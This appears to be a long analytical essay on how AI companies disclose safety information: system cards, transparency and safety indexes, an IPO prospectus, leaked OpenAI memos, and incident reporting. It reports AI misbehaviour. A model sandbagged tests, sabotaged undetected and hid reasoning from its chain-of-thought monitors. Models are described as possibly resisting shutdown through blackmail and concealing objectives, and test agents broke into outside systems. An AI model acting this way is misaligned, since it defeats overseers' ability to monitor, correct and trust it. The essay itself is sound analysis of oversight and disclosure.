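The claim about monitoring is the most informative because it is unwelcome and bears on the claim about alignment. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and OpenAI's monitors check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected.

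OpenAI calls Astra better aligned partly because it received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitors do, the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that it left less evidence. OpenAI answers that the worrying results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol across its alignment tests overall. That is a reasonable reply, although it depends on other tests being harder to fool. OpenAI also says the findings show a need for alignment audits that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

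### Testing time, missing tests, internal use and dissent

Failing to find a flaw means little unless the reader knows how long testers looked. Suppose testers would find a particular flaw on average once in 20 days of work. They would miss it 78 per cent of the time in five days of testing, but only 5 per cent of the time in 60 days. Anthropic writes in its summary that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, which it could write after either five or 60 days of testing. METR's testing period, 10 business days, is one of the few that are stated. OpenAI gives no testing period in its overview, although it had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it realised that the model might reach the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

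Neither company says in these summaries how many tests it ran and left out. Anthropic carefully limits its claims about computer attacks and hidden malicious instructions to the evaluations "we report", which leaves open whether there were others. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of an earlier model, thezvi complained that older cards from both Google and Anthropic described tests and said the companies had learned much from them, but withheld the results. That is annoying, but outsiders at least knew those tests existed, while the reader of the invented release did not know there was a fifth test.

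Employees usually use a model before customers do, and Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. The report has a section on the review a model must pass before internal deployment and a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use afterwards. OpenAI writes that Astra-class models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and that it isolates these models more strictly and monitors everything they do internally. OpenAI doesn't say when internal use of Astra began or what went wrong during that use.

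The overview does not mention staff disagreement. Anthropic's risk report has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk, but none of the headings before that chapter's appendix mentions objections from employees. Anthropic has therefore made a regular place for Claude's criticism before doing the same for its staff.

A card can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card. On 22 September, nineteen days after the release, it corrected Astra's scores on a test of medical answers because the earlier runs had been set up wrongly, and added results from updated alignment tests. Some early readers will have relied on the wrong scores, but anyone can see from the log that they were wrong and when OpenAI replaced them.

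### Counting what companies disclose

Two cards are too few to judge the industry by, so several groups score many companies against the same criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, covers the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

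Each indicator on their list has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as its properties, its release and its effects on society. For one indicator, a company has to name its top five sources for a given type of training data. The team gathers information, scores each company out of 100 and lets companies clarify their practices.

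| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material found by the team |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports written by the companies for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the team's own search for six |

IBM came first in 2025 with a score of 95, and was the only company to satisfy six of the indicators. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

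The three averages partly reflect changes in the scoring method and in which companies were scored. Much of the 2024 rise came from the new method, which let companies score points for including previously unpublished information in their reports. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote many of the indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, all of which fell below the average. Anthropic was among the companies that submitted no report, and companies that write their own tend to score considerably higher.

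The new entrants can't account for the whole fall, because six companies lost points between 2024 and 2025: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder indicators may explain the small losses, but probably not the gap between Amazon and Meta, since both were scored on the same indicators. The clearest evidence of a decline is when a company stops disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It was still among the three highest scorers.

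The most useful finding for readers of system cards is that companies commonly publish test results, but often with too little detail about method for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This overlap matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

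### Safety frameworks as promises

A company can satisfy an indicator by publishing a document, whatever the document commits it to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the commitments themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with the passages they relied on and a suggestion for improvement.

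Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Standards from industries with decades of experience may be too demanding for a young one, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

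The gap was widest in governance, which also covers disclosure. The median score there was 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best practice would have scored 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment worded this way.

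Every company also scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk relative to competitors', so each can still meet its own standard if all become less careful together. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without logging or justifying the changes, so outsiders cannot tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

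The scores reflect what the frameworks contain, and the raters acknowledge that practice may differ. A company would score well for a polished document that everyone ignores, and badly for a vague one even if its staff are careful.

### Grading companies on their own evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each area from A to F against absolute standards. They chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

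| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | No |

Eight of the nine companies got a higher grade for sharing information than they got overall, and Meta got a D+ for both. All nine got their lowest grade, or tied for their lowest, on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. None got more than a D+ in that category. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits.

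The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are also more willing to answer questions. But answering also helps a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators, and indirectly, because the answers give the experts evidence they would not otherwise have. The effect is not always large. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 overall on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87.

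A company gets a low grade if it never ran a test or if it ran one and didn't publish the results, though in the second case it may be managing the risk well. A company can also raise its grade by writing up what it already does, without changing how it treats its models. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them gives the experts more to criticise than one that doesn't look, so it may get a lower grade unless they take care to reward looking.

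The institute has some protection against this because its experts also consider evidence that doesn't depend on a company's candour: public safety benchmark results, known incidents and lawsuits, and how companies' statements compare with their commercial conduct and lobbying. Grades for internal testing, internal use and governance still mostly depend on that candour. The overall grade also mixes conduct with opinion, because one indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

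Anthropic leads both the framework evaluation and the institute's index, and xAI does badly in the institute's index and the transparency index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three teams worked largely from the same published documents. A company that published a misleading document could have misled all three teams.

### How rare risk disclosure is

The low grades given to AI developers look different once other companies are considered. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for mentions of any of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the passages, and people checked every classification.

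To pass, a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of 8 points either way, which implies about 65 per cent among the companies ranked 101 to 1,000.

When companies acknowledged risks, more than half of the acknowledgements concerned discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy or the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned the dangerous capabilities of AI systems or the race to deploy them at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

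The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed shares. By this standard, both are exceptionally forthcoming, since they have published hundreds of pages on risks that most large companies don't mention. The comparison somewhat favors them, because a bank or retailer that uses a chatbot has less reason to write about misalignment than the company that built it.

### The same risks in a share prospectus

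On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares, which describes its business, finances and risks to prospective investors. The prospectus is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

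Anthropic's warnings about testing are stronger in its prospectus than in what it told customers. In September it told customers that Opus 5.5 had the best alignment scores to date, and mentioned that the tests still had limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported the company's acknowledgement that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of its tests places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in September in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the public version, the company adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives,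 and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

These statements are compatible, because a model can get the best scores ever on a test that is becoming less reliable. But someone who reads only the announcement will trust the scores more than Anthropic's warning to investors justifies.

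The law helps to explain the difference. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly registered shares can sue the company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or leaves out one that investors needed. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Disclosing a risk also helps the company defend itself in court if investors later complain that they weren't warned.

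This makes omitting a risk potentially ruinous, while including one costs little. If Anthropic's lawyers gave a danger one chance in a thousand of happening, and leaving it out would then cost the company $10 billion in claims, the expected cost of omitting it would be $10 million, far more than the cost of adding a paragraph. The lawyers would therefore add the paragraph, and the reader could conclude only that they thought the danger worth mentioning. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

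Length is therefore a poor measure of candour, though the law doesn't explain everything about this prospectus. Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of the September version, compared with about 38 of 277 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and is subject to the same law. They also thought that few if any companies had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. An unusual and specific admission like the one about test awareness is more informative than another page on competition or hackers, because it gives investors a reason to doubt the company's safety claims.

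*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, criticizes the filing's very long list of risks as too reassuring. It objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Investors had little information about safety spending. Wang and Soni found no figure for it in the September version, only a statement that the work is "resource-intensive" and competes for limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic had reported elsewhere that month that safety work took up about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

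The 6% figure is more than most companies disclose, but it is easy to misread. It covers only research computing, not salaries or the computing power that serves customers. A single week may also be atypical, especially if it included a large training run or a round of safety tests. The share depends on what counts as safety work, since training a model to resist jailbreaks both protects the public and improves the product. Readers also can't convert the share into dollars without knowing how much Anthropic spent on research computing that week. Safety's share would be $3 million if the total were $50 million, and $12 million if it were $200 million.

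## What internal memos and messages showed when they became public

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figure for safety's share of research computing, because the company keeps the usage records. OpenAI made a bolder public promise about safety computing in 2023, and people who had worked there later gave reporters a very different number. The OpenAI case is one of several where outsiders can compare what an AI company told the public with memos, messages and testimony from inside it.

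A company's public account can fall short in four ways. The company may leave something out (omission), describe a danger more calmly than its staff do among themselves (tone), publish a fact only after people needed it (timing), or say something in public that can't be reconciled with what it says in private (contradiction). The first three can happen without anyone making a false statement.

### OpenAI's promises about computing and competition

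In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power for training and experiments. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of Sam Altman's business conduct. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received 1 to 2 per cent, on what Tech Brew summarised as the oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

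The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, to be used over four years, and its total kept growing, so the promised amount became a smaller share of the total. For that share to fall to 2 per cent, the total would have had to grow tenfold before OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, which seems unlikely. The company could make a better case by spreading the pledge evenly over the four years. The first year's portion would then be 5 per cent of the old total, or 2 per cent of a total two and a half times as large. But few readers of the announcement would have understood it that way. Murati's reported answer doesn't fit this reading either, since a pledge that small would have been quite realistic.

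OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, reports a reply to the article from an employee who posts as roon and says he is on the alignment team. He said the team still exists and is among the company's largest and best-supplied research programmes. His reply is evidence about 2026, but not about what the earlier team received in 2023. If the four sources are right, OpenAI broke its promise.

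In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Dario Amodei, who led the safety team at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had pushed for this clause. His private notes from the time describe OpenAI's 2019 negotiations with Microsoft over a billion-dollar investment. Amodei put the clause at the top of his list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According to the notes, Altman denied that the provision existed even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told The New Yorker that he doesn't remember this.

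The notes belong to a collection of more than 200 pages that Amodei's colleagues had passed around Silicon Valley before the magazine described it. Anyone with the Microsoft contract could check whether the provision was there. The argument about it is harder to check, but Amodei says he called in another colleague to confirm the text to Altman, so there should be a third witness. A veto over mergers would still have let OpenAI halt its own project or share research with a rival. The veto weakened the public promise without cancelling it, and the charter omits it.

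### The memos behind Altman's dismissal

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it told the public that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, so outsiders could not tell whether he had misled the directors about money, safety or personnel. He was back in his job within five days.

Sutskever, who sat on the board, had earlier sent three other directors about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanations. According to Reuters, he testified at trial that he prepared the material at the board's request and spent about a year gathering evidence. In a sworn deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he confirmed that the memo included screenshots. Some of the images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently so that company devices would hold no trace of them, and he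 sent the final memos as disappearing messages. One memo begins by alleging that Altman shows a "consistent pattern" of several behaviors, and lists lying first.

The New Yorker found no single decisive document in either Sutskever's memos or Amodei's notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes its description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some are ordinary office grievances, such as a claim that Altman offered two people the same job. Three of the episodes that Farrow and Marantz reported, from the memos and from other sources, concern safety procedures:

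- In December 2022 Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved a variety of features in GPT-4, OpenAI's forthcoming model. Helen Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial ones. One let users adapt the model to specific tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.
- Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model in India without completing a required safety review. Altman didn't mention this during many hours of briefing, and Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about it from an employee on her way out of the meeting.
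- In 2023 Altman apparently told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo, the next version, did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. When she asked Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

None of these lapses caused a security crisis, according to the article. An OpenAI representative called the exchange with Kwon "not a big deal" but did not dispute that it happened.

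Altman gave these assurances to directors and colleagues, so any contradiction was inside the company. The board left the public uninformed by mentioning none of the three when it dismissed him. It is the body closest to a chief executive and can question and remove him, yet it learned about the unapproved features only because one director asked to see the paperwork.

The directors who left after Altman's return agreed to go on the condition that the allegations be investigated. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay. The company published about 800 words, which acknowledged a breakdown in trust. People involved told The New Yorker that no report came out because nobody had written one, and that the investigators briefed two new directors orally. One of them, Bret Taylor, called the review thorough and independent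 and saw no need for a written report. thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake", but outsiders can't check either description without a written record.

### What the Musk trial added

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The defendants denied it and said he wanted to help xAI, his own AI company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Several people from the memos testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

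Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026) covers Murati's recorded deposition. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Kwon, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board.

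Murati's testimony supports the claim about Kwon, but not the larger story that a safety dispute brought Altman down. She described her criticism as "completely management related". She complained that he undermined her in an already very hard job, and the safety board episode was an example. She also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, as The Standard reported in *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. At the time she feared that the company would fall apart. By her account, the model did get its review, but only because she doubted what Altman had told her.

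*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern that included Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and said he later signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, so his reversal doesn't show that he had stopped believing the allegations. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs more support than most.

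Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and Altman answered that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo said that wasn't his question and asked again. "I do not think so," Altman replied, according to DW. He did not explain in either answer why Kwon's account differed from his. He was more specific about Musk's main claim, arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

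In closing arguments, Molo told the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants could not win. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said that the documents and every other important witness backed Altman, while nothing backed Musk. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. To reach that finding, the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had told the truth, so the verdict neither cleared him of the allegations in the memos nor confirmed them.

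Molo also overlooks that a witness can be wrong about a safety approval and still be right about a donor. Even thezvi, a very harsh critic of Altman, thinks Altman's account of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A leaked rulebook is easier to interpret than a memo about somebody's character because it lists what the company allows. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots, for use by the staff and contractors who built and trained them. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta's position was that its policies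 prohibited content that sexualises children.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, including one that let a chatbot write arguments demeaning people because of their race.

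Stone's explanation is possible, since a bad example can get past reviewers in a document of that length. But contractors can't follow a policy that contradicts their instructions, so the written examples were their policy until somebody removed them. This is the clearest contradiction among these cases because Meta accepted that the text was real and conflicted with what the company said it permitted, so nobody has to weigh one person's memory against another's. However, the rules set the outer limit of what a chatbot could say, and they don't show how often chatbots had such conversations with children.

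### Amodei on OpenAI's Pentagon deal

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The US government turned against the company, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards. Anthropic argued publicly about the principles involved, but Amodei was much ruder in a message to staff. He called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and said OpenAI had accepted the deal because it cared about placating its employees, while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses.

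The message leaked to the press in March. Amodei apologised for its tone the next day, saying that he had written it on a difficult day for the company and that it did not reflect his considered views. The apology leaves open whether he still thought the safeguards were for show, and whether they were depends on the contract.

A chief executive's private message to his staff is still written for an audience, so it isn't necessarily more sincere than his public statements. Amodei's employees had just watched their company lose government business over a principle, and he had a strong reason to tell them that the rival who took the work had no principles. The leaked message is good evidence of what he wanted his staff to believe, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. His earlier notes about the Microsoft deal deserve more weight on this point, because he marked them private and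 they describe a clause that somebody can look up.

### Staff messages after Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A colleague wrote in a group chat that they had all been saying this and that it was "just public-facing now". Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The New York Times reported the messages in an article that The Irish Times also carried. A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told the New York Times reporters about similar conversations in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of them said that some workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

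Anthropic had concluded in its risk report the month before that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, which seems hard to reconcile with the chat. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, went further in public on the day Coxon resigned, putting the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

The two statements are compatible. The risk report covers particular models at a particular time, while Hubinger was talking about ten years of future systems. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 1 per cent a year, and people who give such estimates usually expect most of the danger to come from later, much more capable models. The statements differ mainly in tone, but the report also leaves something out. Someone who reads only the report learns that today's models are probably safe enough, but not that some of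 the staff are frightened of where the company is going.

The gap between private and public statements also closed quickly. In the same week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. That Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind published their own worries under their names. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme, so the companies had not necessarily been silencing anyone.

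### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Several thought their executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared that profits would come first.

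An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already called internal use the greater danger. If that is right, reserving the best models for internal use, as some staff want, would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

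Neither company denied that the debates were taking place. But Mills had only sources, while Farrow and Marantz also had documents, and two dozen sources can't establish how many employees share a view. Anthropic alone had more than 2,000 employees a year earlier, so two dozen people would be about 1 per cent of its staff, and some of those who described the debates worked at neither company. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The sources can tell us that a serious argument was going on, but the claim that "many" employees shared a view is their estimate.

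There is also good evidence that private and public statements differed less than the article's headline suggests. More than 1,100 staff signed an open letter in July 2026, and both companies endorsed it. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Altman promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's prospectus had also partly disclosed the problem of hidden reasoning.

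Outsiders who followed all this already knew that staff and executives were worried. They did not know which unreleased models had escaped control in which tests, how bad the results were, or who had argued against training the next model. Executives had shared their fears freely but disclosed much less about the findings behind them, so the remaining gap between the public and internal accounts was mostly due to omission. The omission may turn out to be a delay if the companies publish the results when they release the models. If they never release the models, there may be no system card in which to publish the results.

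### Which internal records get out

We can't use these cases to estimate how often companies mislead the public, because the cases aren't a random sample. People leak documents that alarm or anger them, and reporters publish the ones that readers will find surprising. A memo in which everyone agrees that a test went well is unlikely to be leaked or published.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 documents about safety in a year, and 50 of them contradict something the company has said publicly. Each of those 50 has a 1 in 10 chance of leaking, and each of the other 950 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, about six documents will leak, and five of them will contradict the company's public statements. A reader who took the leaks as typical would think that more than 80 per cent of the company's safety documents did so, when the true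 figure is 5 per cent.

In a lawsuit, lawyers request documents that might help their client and show the jury the most helpful ones. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence that Altman was untrustworthy. But the other side can cross-examine witnesses and produce its own documents. Without that, outsiders might never have heard Murati say that her complaint was about management.

Some companies are also more exposed to disclosure than others. OpenAI has been through the failed dismissal of its chief executive, a lawsuit from a founder and the departure of senior people who started competing companies. xAI's safety discussions have not faced similar scrutiny, although it came last or nearly last in the published safety rankings. The lack of embarrassing public memos from xAI or Google DeepMind is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

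The sample can make companies look better as well as worse. Sutskever used disappearing messages, and WilmerHale gave its findings orally, so some of the most relevant evidence may not survive. Employees may also fear for their jobs or their shares, and how much they dare to disclose depends partly on whistleblower law. Even a surviving record can be wrong, and someone who has only that record may not know that it is disputed. Notes made at the time record the director Holden Karnofsky voting against the creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm, while the official minutes record him abstaining. OpenAI told The New Yorker that several employees remember an abstention.

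Many of the people who supplied these records had something to gain. Amodei, Murati and Sutskever all left OpenAI and founded competitors, and Musk owns one. The insiders who complained about OpenAI's economic research had mostly left or fallen out with their managers. That doesn't make them wrong. People who leave over a safety dispute often know the most about it, and Amodei wrote his notes about the 2019 deal before Anthropic existed, so rivalry can't explain what he put in them, though it could explain why his colleagues later passed them around.

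A claim from such a source needs support from someone who learned of it independently, which is harder to find than the number of witnesses suggests. Murati gave Sutskever material for his memos, Sutskever sent the memos to Toner and McCauley, and all four have since appeared as sources on Altman's honesty. On a point that came from Murati alone, they count as only one witness. The directors also had other grounds, since Toner had asked for the GPT-4 approvals herself and McCauley had heard about India from an employee.

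By this test, the claim about GPT-4 Turbo is the best supported of the three about safety procedures. Murati repeated it under oath. More importantly, Kwon wrote his message at the time, before there was a lawsuit to win, and he is still an executive at OpenAI with no obvious reason to hurt Altman. The message shows that Altman's account of the legal advice surprised Kwon, the lawyer he had cited, but not whether Altman lied or misunderstood something Kwon had said.

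The claim about the superalignment team's computing power has weaker support, even though more people made it. Four people gave similar figures, but all of them worked on the team or closely with it and had the same reason to feel cheated. They may also have been repeating a number they had heard at work. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the team's usage logs from 2023 and 2024.

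## How long AI incidents stay inside the company

Disclosing a break-in is more urgent than disclosing a dispute about old usage logs, because the organisation broken into may have a security hole that it doesn't know about. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Companies announced most such incidents weeks or months afterwards, according to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*.

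The delay in disclosing an AI incident has two parts. The time to detect runs from the incident until the company discovers it, and depends on how well the company watches its models. The time to tell runs from then until the company reports it, and depends on what people decide. Better monitoring would shorten the delay at a company that takes 60 days to discover a break-in and reports it the next day, but not at one that discovers it after a day and reports it 60 days later.

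### Who decides at each step

A company may first learn of an incident through an alert from its monitoring software. When an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Without an alert, the company finds out only when somebody goes back through old logs.

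Security staff then work out what the model touched and whom it affected. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described its response in dated updates. OpenAI brought in outside advisers early, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and planned to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and another committee after the review.

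OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers how the company notifies outsiders of flaws in their software. When a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure, and a programme manager coordinates it and keeps the records. OpenAI prefers to write to the affected party's security mailbox or file a private report. This works well for an ordinary bug, but it leaves technical staff to decide whom to tell and how urgently.

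On 16 September, OpenAI set rules for the last step, publication, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Employees flag possible cases, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. These are mainly cases that involve third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

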